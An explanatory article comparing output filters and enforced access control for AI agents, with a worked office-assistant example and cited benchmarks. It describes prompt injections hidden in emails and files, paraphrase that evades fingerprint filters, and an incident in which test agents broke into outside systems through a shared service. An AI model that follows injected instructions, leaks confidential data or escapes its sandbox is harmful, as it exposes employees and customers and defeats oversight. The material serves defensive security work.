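# Output filtering and enforced access control as safeguards for AI agents

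## How an agent can leak information, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools to read data and to act. Companies give agents access to the mailboxes, calendars, customer records and shared documents they need for their work, and usually a way to send messages. An agent with both can pass on what it has read to someone who should not have it. Output filtering and enforced access control are two safeguards against this. An output filter inspects what the agent produces and blocks or edits what looks harmful. Enforced access control checks each attempt to read data or take an action before allowing it, and the agent cannot skip the check. Engineers disagree about which safeguard to rely on more, and much of the disagreement is about how an agent works and how information gets out of it.

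### The loop, and an office assistant inside it

A language model only produces text, and a surrounding program turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how that program works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to do something, such as read a file or send an email. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. The model's context is all the text available to it when it produces each response.

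An agent's context mostly grows as it works. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt and also includes earlier turns of the conversation, so a file the agent opened at the start is still in the context when it writes an email twenty steps later. When the context gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that keeps the substance, so a confidential fact can presumably remain after the document it came from is gone.

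Take an office assistant at a firm that makes pumps. The sales manager tells it to answer a customer's email and let her know who is looking after her account. The run might go like this:

1. The assistant opens the customer's email. She wants a price for forty pumps and wonders why nobody has written to her for two weeks.
2. It opens the price list, which is public.
3. It looks up her account manager in the staff folder and opens a confidential personnel note. He is on leave after surgery, he returns in March, he is on reduced pay, and a named colleague is covering for him.
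4. It drafts a reply and calls the email tool to send it.
5. It tells the sales manager that the customer has her answer.

A good reply gives the customer the price and the colleague's name, while a reply that leaks also mentions, in an apology, that her usual contact is recovering from an operation. The assistant had a decent reason to open the note, since it contained the colleague's name. The case is awkward because the same note also contains several facts the customer should not get.

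Security engineers call a place where data enters the context a source, and a place where data or an effect leaves it a sink. The email, the price list and the note are sources here, and the email tool is a sink. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can make a web request can also send data out, even by just loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Ordinary browsing also leaks information. *SPILLage* (2026) ran web agents 1,080 times on live shopping sites and found that they overshared five times as much through their behaviour on the site as through the text they entered.

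Willison's trifecta is private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. A mailbox nearly provides all three by itself, because it holds private messages, accepts messages from strangers and can send replies. Keeping the three apart is hard because the task needs them together. The assistant cannot answer the customer without having her email, the price and the name in its context at the same time. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with conventional programs, which take different inputs through separate interfaces. An agent holds the user's trusted request and the untrusted results of its tools in one running text, separated only by textual markers.

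### Accident, persuasion and injection

An agent can leak information even when nobody is trying to make it do so. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, each pairing a current model with a piece of agent software, on 936 office tasks. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate to send to the hiring manager. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, comes across the candidate's background check and includes it in the update. Depending on the agent, 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks revealed at least one protected fact to someone who should not have had it. The same agents completed 94% to 99% of the tasks, so high task completion did not prevent leaks. The agents were better at protecting facts that look obviously sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 84.7% of the personal preferences.

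These figures do not estimate how often an office assistant leaks in normal use, because Guo and colleagues reworded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked. But the instructions never asked for the protected facts, and no attacker was present.

A recipient can also persuade the agent to leak information. For example, a customer might say she cannot approve an order until she knows exactly why her contact disappeared, and ask the agent to quote the record. In *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, Cai, Huang and Hou (2026) ran 149 email tasks twice, once with ordinary wording and once with added pressure for exact values, raw records or source evidence. A checker reviewed the drafts and sent bad ones back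 for repair, but the emails still leaked information in 11.4% of the ordinary tasks and 28.2% of the pressured ones. A model from the checker's own family scored the emails, so the absolute rates may be off, but this is less likely to explain the gap between the two conditions.

An agent can leak information even when the recipient doesn't ask a question. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) had an outsider invite an agent to fill in its section of a shared page. The agent wrote someone's confidential health details there, as though this were routine teamwork.

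In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The customer's email could contain a line of white text on a white background telling the assistant to attach the five most recent personnel notes. Wang and colleagues call an injection direct when it arrives in the user's own input and indirect when it is in outside material such as an email or a web page. When the assistant's user is honest, the main concern is indirect injection.

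In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models are vulnerable because they can't separate instructions from data as a database engine can. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which parts are instructions. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges, and he thinks a complete fix may never come. Shim and colleagues are less concerned. They leave injection out of their study, partly because OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model fails six times less often on such attacks than a production model from four months earlier. The two positions are compatible, since a sixfold drop still leaves some failures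 and an attacker can try repeatedly by sending more emails.

Persuasion and injection are hard to tell apart in practice. "Please attach whatever explains the delay" is a request when the customer signs it and an injection when she makes it look like a note from the sales manager, but the model receives text either way. Accidents are more clearly distinct from the other two, which matters for anyone inspecting the agent's output, because nobody has disguised an accidental leak, while someone who wants the information can try to choose the form in which it comes out.

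### Harmful text and the wrong reader

Some text is harmful no matter who receives it. Willison's example is a recipe for napalm, which an attacker might coax out of a chatbot. He calls this jailbreaking and insists that it is a different problem from prompt injection. *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, likewise lists harmful content and the disclosure of sensitive information as separate problems with an agent's output.

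The personnel note is an example of disclosure. The sentence "he is recovering from surgery and returns in March" is acceptable in a message to the personnel department but a leak in a message to a customer. Cai and colleagues state that an agent's permission to read something does not authorise the recipient to receive it. Guo and colleagues base their test on the same principle, which comes from Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as "contextual integrity", in which information should move only in ways that fit the setting it came from. Each protected fact in their tasks therefore has a list of people who must not receive it.

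A check can recognise the napalm recipe from the text alone, but judging the sentence about surgery also requires information about who will read it and often about where the fact came from.

### Where a check can sit

The earliest place to stop a leak is before the agent reads the information. The staff folder could block access to the note, or release only the line that names the colleague. Information that never enters the agent's context cannot leak from it, but an overly strict rule would leave the assistant unable to tell the customer who her new contact is. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that all ten agents it tested picked up data outside the scope of their task, at rates from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The agents that finished more tasks tended to pick up more of this data.

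A check can also run before a tool call, when it can inspect the tool's name, the arguments and the destination. The arguments often contain private details. When *ToolMinimize* (2026) had three production models email a manager to ask for a day off, all three included the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs".

The last place a leak can be stopped is the outgoing text. Cai and colleagues wrap the email tool in code that captures the recipients, subject and body before an email is sent. Only the exact draft that passed inspection can go out, and any change to it triggers a new inspection, so the agent can't choose whether its email is inspected.

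An agent's outgoing text is often part of a tool call, so a developer can easily put a check in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* states that in the company's kit for building agents, an output check runs only on the agent that produces the final output, while a tool check runs on the particular tools to which a developer has attached it. In the pump example, the final output is the remark to the sales manager in step 5, so an output check would inspect a harmless sentence after the email had already gone. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the effect, and it also lets them pause a run until a person approves the call.

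### Terms and measures

An output filter inspects generated content and allows, redacts or blocks it. For example, it can read the draft to the customer and remove the mention of the operation. Access control sets rules on who or what may read, change or send which data, and software outside the model enforces them. That software can block an assistant from opening the staff folder while it answers customer mail, or make the email tool reject outside addresses once the note is in the context. Strict access control requires complete mediation, which means that every access is checked and the check cannot be bypassed. Engineers call the component that does the checking a reference monitor.

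Buyers cannot tell from a product's name which of these safeguards it provides. Data loss prevention (DLP) is the trade's term for products and rules meant to stop sensitive data leaving an organisation, mainly by recognising it. Microsoft lists keywords, regular expressions (patterns for things like card numbers), supporting evidence close to a match, and machine learning among the methods its Purview DLP product uses. But the same product also has a rule for Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, that controls access before Copilot reads the content and does not use this kind of recognition. Microsoft says an administrator can bar Copilot from using the content of any file or email that carries a chosen sensitivity label, a tag such as "Highly Confidential", though the file may still appear among the citations. Another rule in the same product scans what users type into Copilot for card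 or passport numbers, but not the files they upload with it.

Two of the four measures that recur in the experiments are recall, the share of real leaks a filter catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly blocks. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 replies in a month and 50 of them reveal something from a personnel note. A filter that blocks 40 of those 50 has a recall of 80%. If it also blocks 19 of the 950 harmless replies, its false-positive rate is 2%, but nearly a third of the 59 replies it blocked were harmless.

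In this example, protected information still gets out in 10 of 1,000 runs, a leak rate of 1%. Researchers measure the leak rate in different ways. Guo and colleagues' headline figure is the share of tasks with at least one leak. Shim and colleagues report both that share and the share of protected items that got out. The two can differ a good deal. If a reply mentions the surgery but not the return date or the reduced pay, only one of the three protected items has leaked, but the whole run counts as a leak.

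Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the safeguard in place. In the example, 941 replies reach a customer, so utility is 94.1% if a leaking reply counts as a completed task. Shim and colleagues note that a defence that blocks everything leaks nothing, so leak rates mean little without the utility figure.

AWS's guidance recommends filters that inspect every outbound path, including messages between agents, writes to memory and audit logs, instead of trusting the model to filter its own output. David C prefers enforced access control, in which deterministic safeguards outside the model limit what the system can do, however badly the model is fooled. Shim and colleagues add a content check to enforced access control. Code that the agent cannot bypass intercepts every outgoing call, and if the recipient has no standing clearance, a separate model compares the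 text with the protected records.

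## The case for filtering what the agent produces

The pump company's assistant needed the personnel note to answer the customer, and the damage came only later, from one clause in an outgoing email. Engineers who build output filters conclude that they should inspect the email.

### Permission to read and permission to tell

Contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's account of privacy, treats every disclosure as a flow of information. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a flow as the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions on which the sender may pass it on. A postal address may be appropriate in a message that arranges a delivery but not in a product-support request. File permissions cover very little of this because they only control who may open a file. Dong and colleagues argue that tool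 permissions don't add much, since they control whether an agent may call a tool but not which facts it may include in the call, or for which destination.

An administrator could try to write finer permissions, but the list would be long. *Say Something Else* (2026) points out that the same detail may be fine to share with a close friend, risky with a manager and unnecessary in a conversation about housing, and that people often disagree about what violates privacy. It concludes that fixed filtering rules alone cannot handle this, which is as much an argument against crude filters as against permissions. Unlike a rule written in advance, however, a check on the finished draft can take into account the final recipient and wording.

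The timing of a check also matters for agents with a long memory. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a user who shares medical information while asking for health advice. The agent receives it legitimately, so a check at that point would find nothing wrong. The harm comes when the information later turns up in a setting with different norms.

Agents are unreliable judges of what is appropriate, although leaving the decision to them would be simpler. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another tried to get it. The holder shared it with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with others who had no right to it.

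These arguments show that something has to examine the flow itself, but not that it has to be a filter that reads text. Dong and colleagues call for inspecting each tool call's contents, purpose and destination, but to do this they build a reference monitor that also uses the origin of each value.

### Knowledge that is in no file

An agent can disclose information its model learned in training, as well as information from files it opens. What the model learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why engineers cannot find and delete one fact in the weights the way they can delete a row from a database. The dependable alternative is to remove the source document from the training data and train a new model, which is often prohibitively expensive.

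Even retraining a model without the unwanted data doesn't guarantee that it will stop producing similar content. If a developer removed every copyrighted image of Spider-Man from the training data, the new model might still produce something that looks like Spider-Man, because models generalise beyond what they have seen. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making models forget, reaches a similar view and calls suppression the more pragmatic option. Suppression leaves the knowledge in the model but stops the model from producing it.

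Access control is of little use here, because a company can decide who may use the model but can't restrict access to a single fact inside it. Anthropic therefore guards against dangerous weapons knowledge with classifiers that check answers as the model generates them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on live traffic of a later version that reads each answer together with the question.

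This is the strongest argument for filtering content like the napalm recipe. It is much weaker for the personnel note, because the information about the surgery was in the model's context and software could have kept it out. The argument would apply there only if the pump company had trained a model on its personnel records. Bogen and colleagues also warn that suppression is imperfect, partly because no filter can control what people do with an output after they receive it.

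### Leaks nobody intended

Filter builders also argue that most leaks are accidents, and figures for human staff suggest the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *Employee Data Breaches Surge to Seven-Year High* reports that UK organisations notified the regulator of 3,872 breaches of employee data in 2025, and that 2,304 of them, about 60%, did not involve a cyberattack. The law firm Slaughter and May says non-cyber breaches have made up the vast majority of all breaches notified each year since 2019.

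But these totals include lost laptops and unshredded paperwork, which no output filter could have stopped. Figures from the Channel Island of Guernsey are a closer match. Its data protection authority, the ODPA, received 61 breach reports in the last quarter of 2025, and ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025* lists emails to the wrong recipient as the most common type. ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics* shows that they were still the most common type in early 2026. The numbers are small, and the senders were presumably mostly people rather than AI agents.

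Agents also share information they should withhold. *CI-Work* (2026), a Microsoft benchmark, gave agents office tasks in which useful material appeared alongside related material they should not pass on. LeadDev reports that leading models broke the sharing norms at rates of 16% to 51%. Asking an agent to be thorough increased violations. Pointing it at the relevant documents nearly doubled the violation rate, and the agent also conveyed less of the essential information.

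Filters are well suited to catching accidental leaks because nobody is trying to get past them. A card number included in an email by mistake is still written as a card number. But language models reword most of what they read, so an accidental leak can easily be reworded too. Whether a filter catches the reworded version depends on how the filter works.

### How filters recognise sensitive text

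The simplest technique is to match a pattern. Microsoft's *Credit card number* pattern looks for a run of 14 to 19 digits that also passes the Luhn check, which is designed to catch mistyped numbers. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. For example, 1826 passes because 6 + 4 + 8 + 2 = 20. Nine in ten random strings of digits fail, so the check removes most order numbers that happen to be the right length. A phrase such as "expiry date" or "security code" within 300 characters of the number raises the match from low to high confidence.

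Pattern matching can find a card number that the company has never seen before, but it can't show whose card it is or that a customer is entitled to see her own number. It also can't distinguish a working password from a made-up one in a manual if both have the same format. And it can't detect sensitive information that has no fixed format, such as "recovering from an operation".

Exact matching looks for the company's real values instead of anything in the same general format. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a table of up to 100 million rows, which the company can refresh daily. For the pump company, each row might hold an employee's staff number, name and date of birth. Software turns each value into a hash, a code that is impractical to reverse, and adds a random "salt" to make the codes harder to guess. The company uploads only the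 hashes. The filter then hashes values in outgoing text and compares them with the uploaded hashes.

The search first looks for one primary field, which must follow a recognisable pattern, and then for supporting fields nearby. An email containing the absent manager's staff number and name would match, while a random number of the same length would not. But the sentence about his surgery would get through even if the table had a column for medical conditions, because the email contains no staff number to start the search.

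Document fingerprints can protect prose. The standard method comes from Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, a 1997 paper that grew out of the search for near-identical web pages. The software splits a text into every run of *w* consecutive words, which Broder calls shingles. To test whether text A appears inside text B, it computes the containment:

c(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

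S(A) is the set of shingles in A, so the formula gives the share of A's shingles that also occur in B. Broder's other measure, resemblance, divides the number of shared shingles by the number of distinct shingles in the two texts combined. Containment is the better measure for leaks. If an email of 100 distinct shingles includes all ten from a confidential sentence, the sentence's containment in the email is 100%, but the resemblance between the two is only 10%.

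Suppose the personnel note contains the sentence "He is recovering from surgery and returns in March on reduced pay." It has twelve words and therefore ten three-word shingles: "he is recovering", "is recovering from", "recovering from surgery", "from surgery and", "surgery and returns", "and returns in", "returns in March", "in March on", "March on reduced" and "on reduced pay". The assistant might put the same facts into its email in any of these ways:

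| Text in the email | Shingles shared with the note | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| He is recovering from surgery and returns in March on reduced pay | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| He is recovering from an operation and returns in March on reduced pay | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| He is recovering from an operation and is back in March on reduced pay | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| He is recovering from an operation and is back in March on partial pay | 3 of 10 | 30% |
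| Your usual contact had an operation, so he is away until spring and earning less | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Changing one word can break up to *w* shingles, so three small substitutions lower the sentence's score from 100% to 30%, though a reader would learn exactly the same things from it. The full paraphrase scores zero but still reveals the operation, the rough date of return and the cut in pay.

Shorter shingles don't solve the problem. With single-word shingles, the paraphrase shares "he", "is" and "and" with the note and scores 25%. But the harmless reply "He is in the office and returns your call on Monday" scores 50%, so a threshold low enough to catch the leak would also block that reply.

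Microsoft markets fingerprinting mainly for standard forms. For instance, an administrator uploads a blank patent form, and the filter detects outgoing filled-in copies. The template should have at least 256 characters, so the sentence about the surgery would be too short to use as a template by itself. Administrators can set the required match from 30% to 90%, or demand an exact match. Microsoft's *Step 4* gives 50%, 70% and 90% as example thresholds for low, medium and high confidence, and warns that just saving a file as a PDF or adding a header can prevent an exact match. If the product's percentages worked like Broder's containment, the version with one substitution would be a medium-confidence match and the version with three would go undetected.

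A trained classifier depends less on exact wording. Microsoft's *Learn about trainable classifiers* explains that an administrator gives the software examples that definitely belong to a category and others that definitely don't, then corrects its predictions. The method suits contracts and personnel records, which follow no fixed format. Microsoft's *Step 3* recommends combining classifiers with patterns, for example to find business contracts worth more than $100,000.

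Such a classifier could recognise a personnel note even if it shared no sentence with the training examples. A leak in an email is harder to catch because the revealing clause is a small part of a polite message about pumps, and a classifier trained on whole records may well let it through. The classifier also assigns the same category whoever receives the text, so someone has to write a separate rule about where personnel records may go.

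The most flexible technique is to have a language model judge the text against a written policy. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) does this for the prompts that programmers send to coding agents. Its policy is a 106-line plain text file that defines eight categories of sensitive content, sets out when to allow, block or review a prompt, and gives twelve examples. A compliance officer can edit the policy without changing any code, and Park and colleagues spent about 15 minutes refining theirs. If the judging model takes too long or returns an unusable answer, the software blocks the prompt.

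PolicyGuard stopped 96.5% of the sensitive prompts in a synthetic test, and its errors show where the technique is weak. It missed prompts that referred to a password without quoting it, and unmarked confidential business data. It wrongly blocked questions about how to replace old access keys, even though the questions contained no keys. It also checks each prompt separately, so it can miss one that is sensitive only because of an earlier message.

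An email filter would need to consider who will receive a text, which PolicyGuard does not do. Microsoft's November 2025 post *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a tool that does, called PrivacyChecker. It has a model list each information flow in a task, with its sender, recipient, subject and type of information, and decide whether to allow it. On a standard test, this cut the leak rate from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. PrivacyChecker can run as a separate gate before the agent acts, or as extra instructions in the agent's own prompt. Only the gate is an independent check, because the instructions rely on the agent to follow them.

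A language model has a good chance of catching "your usual contact had an operation", the paraphrase on which the fingerprint scored zero, if it is given the recipient and a rule that staff health information goes only to the personnel department. "He is back in March" is harder to catch, because it could have come from a public out-of-office message and nothing in the words shows that it came from a confidential note. For such cases, the content check in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* compares the outgoing text with the protected records, so somebody has to identify those records first.

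### A filter at PayPal

Companies can add a filter without rebuilding the tools their agents use, and for a large company this may be the deciding argument. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes a gateway that PayPal placed between its own software and its language model providers. Hundreds of applications were already running, and the engineers ruled out any plan that required every team to update its integration. By September 2026 the gateway was handling roughly 200 billion tokens a day for more than 12,000 developers.

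The filter mainly inspects prompts on their way to outside model providers. Although these prompts are inputs to the model, they are also data leaving PayPal. The same would be true at the pump company if it rented its model. Once the assistant opened the personnel note, the note would be part of the context and would go to the provider again at every later step.

PayPal's engineers combine pattern rules with a detection model they trained for the purpose and run on the company's own systems. They found patterns alone insufficient because whether a date or number is sensitive depends on the text around it. Each use case has its own policy, and not every use case needs the filter. A policy can block the request, mask or remove the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes. Masking can ruin the task, since a model can't apply an age limit if the date of birth is masked. With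 substitutes, the provider receives a false value in the right format, and the gateway puts the real one back into the response.

Because of that last step, the filter hides real names from the provider but not from the customer. If the assistant's draft named the absent manager, the provider would see an invented name, but the gateway would restore the real one before the draft reached the email tool, and the customer could still read about his operation. PayPal has a separate platform that governs which tools an agent may reach, and its engineers are still working on extending the gateway to tool calls and autonomous agents.

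If a check cannot finish, the gateway doesn't send the request. Sasidharan and colleagues reason that a data-protection rule that silently stops working during an outage "is not a rule". Applications using the gateway's main interface never hold the provider's access key, and this access control makes the filter harder to bypass. The engineers write that the detection "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing that no sensitive value is ever sent", and that its accuracy varies with the type of data. They treat it as an addition to data classification and contracts with the providers.

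### Covering every way out

PayPal's filter covers one route by which data can leave the company, and an agent usually has several. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* warns, "Every output path is a potential exfiltration path." An attacker may target an output other than the reply the user sees, so filtering only that reply is not enough. AWS recommends masking most personal data, which keeps the message usable, and blocking passwords and private keys outright. Memory can be easy to overlook. AWS's memory service removes personal data from long-term records by default, but its short-term memory keeps the original content unless a developer filters it first.

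A filter on every path can also serve as an alarm. A single blocked email may be an accident, but a sudden rise in blocked emails may indicate an injection attack. AWS advises developers to log every decision and set alerts for such increases. It also warns against rules that are too broad. If a filter masks too much legitimate text, users find ways around it and teams weaken it or switch it off.

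AWS advises companies with mature systems to log each filtering decision, along with the input and output that led to it, so that auditors can review them. Unless the company also masks these entries, the log will contain the sentences that the filter kept out of the emails, and someone will have to decide who may read it.

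## The case for controlling every access

An output filter has to recognise a leak from the words of a message, whereas enforced access control checks each request against a rule, using facts such as who the user is, which file the agent is requesting and where the email is going. The idea is more than fifty years old and began as a way to control untrusted programs.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) has as its main concern the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to reach files above their clearance. Operating systems of the day ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code could read any part of memory, so a single flaw could expose everything.

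Anderson proposed the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks whether the program's user may do so. It also checks the kind of access, so permission to read a file doesn't include permission to change it. The same checks apply regardless of who wrote the program or what it is for. This suits AI agents, because nobody can predict an agent's next step by reading its code.

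Anderson set three requirements for the monitor, and each matters more when an outsider can talk the program into things.

The monitor must be tamper-proof. An ordinary program rarely tampers with the rules that confine it, but an agent may try if someone persuades it to. If the pump company keeps its policy in a file that the assistant can edit, an attacker can use the white text in the customer's email to instruct the assistant to change the policy.

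The monitor must also run on every access. If the company checks the email tool but not the browser, an attacker can inject an instruction to load a web address that contains the personnel note. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at institutions including Google, NVIDIA and several universities, traces an incident in OpenAI's internal tests to a gap of this kind. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which made outside requests on their behalf. The agents then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

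Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test, because Anderson wanted engineers to be able to prove it correct. A page of rules and the code that applies them might meet that standard, but a language model with billions of weights doesn't. A model that judges whether each action is safe is therefore not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, even if it performs well.

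Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed complete mediation among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle requires a check on every access to every object and a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change in the meantime.

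Under another of their principles, least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. The main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error, which suits agents well because they often leak information with no attacker present.

Saltzer and Schroeder also want systems to refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of what to refuse lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. Most output filters work from such a list, so the paraphrase that scored zero against the document fingerprint would have gone out.

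They didn't think such principles made a system safe. They warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the whole system.

### Why the check belongs outside the context

Anderson's malicious user had to write a program, but someone may be able to misuse an agent just by getting a sentence into its context. Silverlock writes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." An instruction never to reveal personnel information is text in the same context, so anyone who can add text there can argue against it.

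*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that developers should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce the rules in software around it. Developers can do this without assuming that the model is malicious, since the rules apply whether an injection, a mistake or a goal of its own leads the agent to attempt a forbidden action. The rules also still apply after the company switches to a different model.

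Adding a second model as a guard doesn't solve the problem. The guard also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, and nobody can specify exactly which actions it will allow. Removing the randomness from its answers doesn't help much either, because an attacker can still reword the text to get a wrong answer.

What a check reads matters as well as where it runs. A classifier on a separate server is outside the assistant's context, but if it reads the assistant's draft, the customer still has some influence over its input. A check on the recipient's address is harder to manipulate. The customer might persuade the assistant to pick a bad address, but she can't make the check read a different address from the one the assistant picked.

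The position paper concedes that better models and model-based defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that enforcement takes engineering effort, slows agents down and prevents some useful work. Whether enforcement is worth these drawbacks depends on what a company needs. A company that just wants fewer leaks might do well enough with a good model and a good filter. If it has to guarantee that a certain action cannot happen, it needs enforcement, and the guarantee covers only what the enforcement rules describe.

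Writing access rules for an agent is hard. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent gets a new task with every request. Software also can't enforce "Do not share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive". According to the paper, reliably translating such instructions into formal rules is an open research problem.

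### Building the controls for an agent

Silverlock's design, a proposal without test results, starts with the agent's credentials. Companies often give software a long-lived key with broad access, which still works after the agent has finished. He would instead issue a credential for a single task and have it expire when the task ends. The credential allows only what a pre-approved template and the user's own permissions both allow, further limited by the company's other policies. At the pump company, the template might allow the assistant to read one email, the price list and a list of who is covering for whom, and to reply to the sender, all within ten minutes. The credential works only with a second key, which the surrounding program keeps from the model, so the agent can't give away a credential that works by itself.

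A document search should return only documents that the person asking is allowed to open. This is manageable for one user, but Silverlock identifies no widely deployed system that does it from end to end for an agent shared by a team. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't. An agent that has summarised the figures for Alice might answer Bob using the same context or a saved copy of the answer it gave her. The company can run the agent separately for each person or limit it to documents that both are allowed to read, but either choice makes a shared agent less useful.

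Every tool call goes through a policy check that refuses any call not listed in the task's permissions. As in Cai and colleagues' email wrapper, only the exact request that passed can go ahead, so nothing can change an email's recipient after the check.

Checks on tools achieve little if the agent can open its own connection to the internet. Silverlock therefore sends all outgoing traffic, including traffic from programs the agent starts, through a point that permits only certain destinations. This control can usually check a message's destination but not its contents, so it could block an unknown server but not a bad email to an approved customer. It still provides a useful second barrier, so that a bug in the tool checks doesn't also open the network.

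Agents that write and run their own code need a different kind of check, since one program can contain many actions. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) check the whole program before it runs. They use Haskell, a programming language in which a program's type shows what effects it may have on the outside world. For example, if the required type only allows the program to return a whole number, the type checker rejects any program that would also delete files. To open a file, the program needs a token for the right folder, which it can't create by writing out a file path. A prompt injection may still cause the model to write a malicious program, but the program won't run if it breaks the policy.

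### One email through a written policy

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE that applies written rules to an agent's actions. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. The rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. Adapted to the pump company, their main example might look like this, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

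```
Outside(e) :- CustomerEmail(e).
Outside(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Outside(f).
Private(e) :- PersonnelFile(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Private(f).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalEmail(a), Outside(a), Private(a).
```

The first pair of rules marks the customer's email, and anything that depends on it, as influenced from outside. The second pair does the same for personnel files and private information. The last rule blocks an email to an external address if both marks apply. When the assistant tries to send its apology, the check goes as follows:

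1. The assistant calls the email tool with the customer's address and the draft. FORGE suspends the call.
2. FORGE looks up what the draft depends on. The model wrote it with the customer's email, the price list and the personnel note in its context, so the draft counts as depending on all three.
3. The customer's email makes `Outside` true of the call, and the personnel note makes `Private` true of it.
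4. The address is external, so all the conditions for `Deny` hold. FORGE blocks the email and tells the assistant why.

The rules don't depend on the draft's wording, so rewording the sentence about surgery makes no difference. But they also block the good reply, which contains only the price and the colleague's name, because the assistant wrote it with the same note in its context. Under least privilege, the staff folder would give the assistant only the colleague's name, so no personnel file would enter the record and the rules would allow the good reply.

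The policy also protects more against injections than against accidental leaks. Suppose the sales manager asks the assistant to tell a supplier about the absence, and no outside text is in the context. `Outside` is then false, so the policy allows an email that mentions the operation. To stop accidental leaks as well, the company would have to remove that condition, which would block more email.

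Other systems enforce rules on tool calls without tracing influence in this way. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Progent, as a language for fine-grained privileges over tools and data. Palumbo and colleagues credit Progent and a similar system, AgentSpec, with deterministic enforcement but not with tracking which events influenced an action. A rule about a single call, such as one restricting email to approved addresses, would stop the assistant from sending the note to a stranger but not from mentioning the operation to the customer, whose address is approved.

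Someone also has to write all these rules. Abaev and colleagues point out that a policy for a travel assistant can't list every possible destination. Their system, AgentGuardian, learns rules from records of the agent's normal work during a trial period. It generalises from the inputs it has seen, for instance from individual addresses to any address at the company, and permits only sequences of tool calls that occurred in the trial. This assumes that the agent behaved properly during the trial. If the pump assistant had routinely mentioned staff illnesses to customers, the learned policy would presumably allow it.

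Palumbo and colleagues can use a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog. Because the model may drop a condition or invent one, they check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. Although a model helps write the policy, the resulting rules don't change when a customer writes something persuasive.

### Enforced rules against a written instruction

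Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a file system with four levels of secrecy and an email tool whose recipients had security clearances. The user asked an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to summarise a company's conflicts of interest. The relevant file ended with a fake system update containing an order, supposedly approved by executives, to send top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor".

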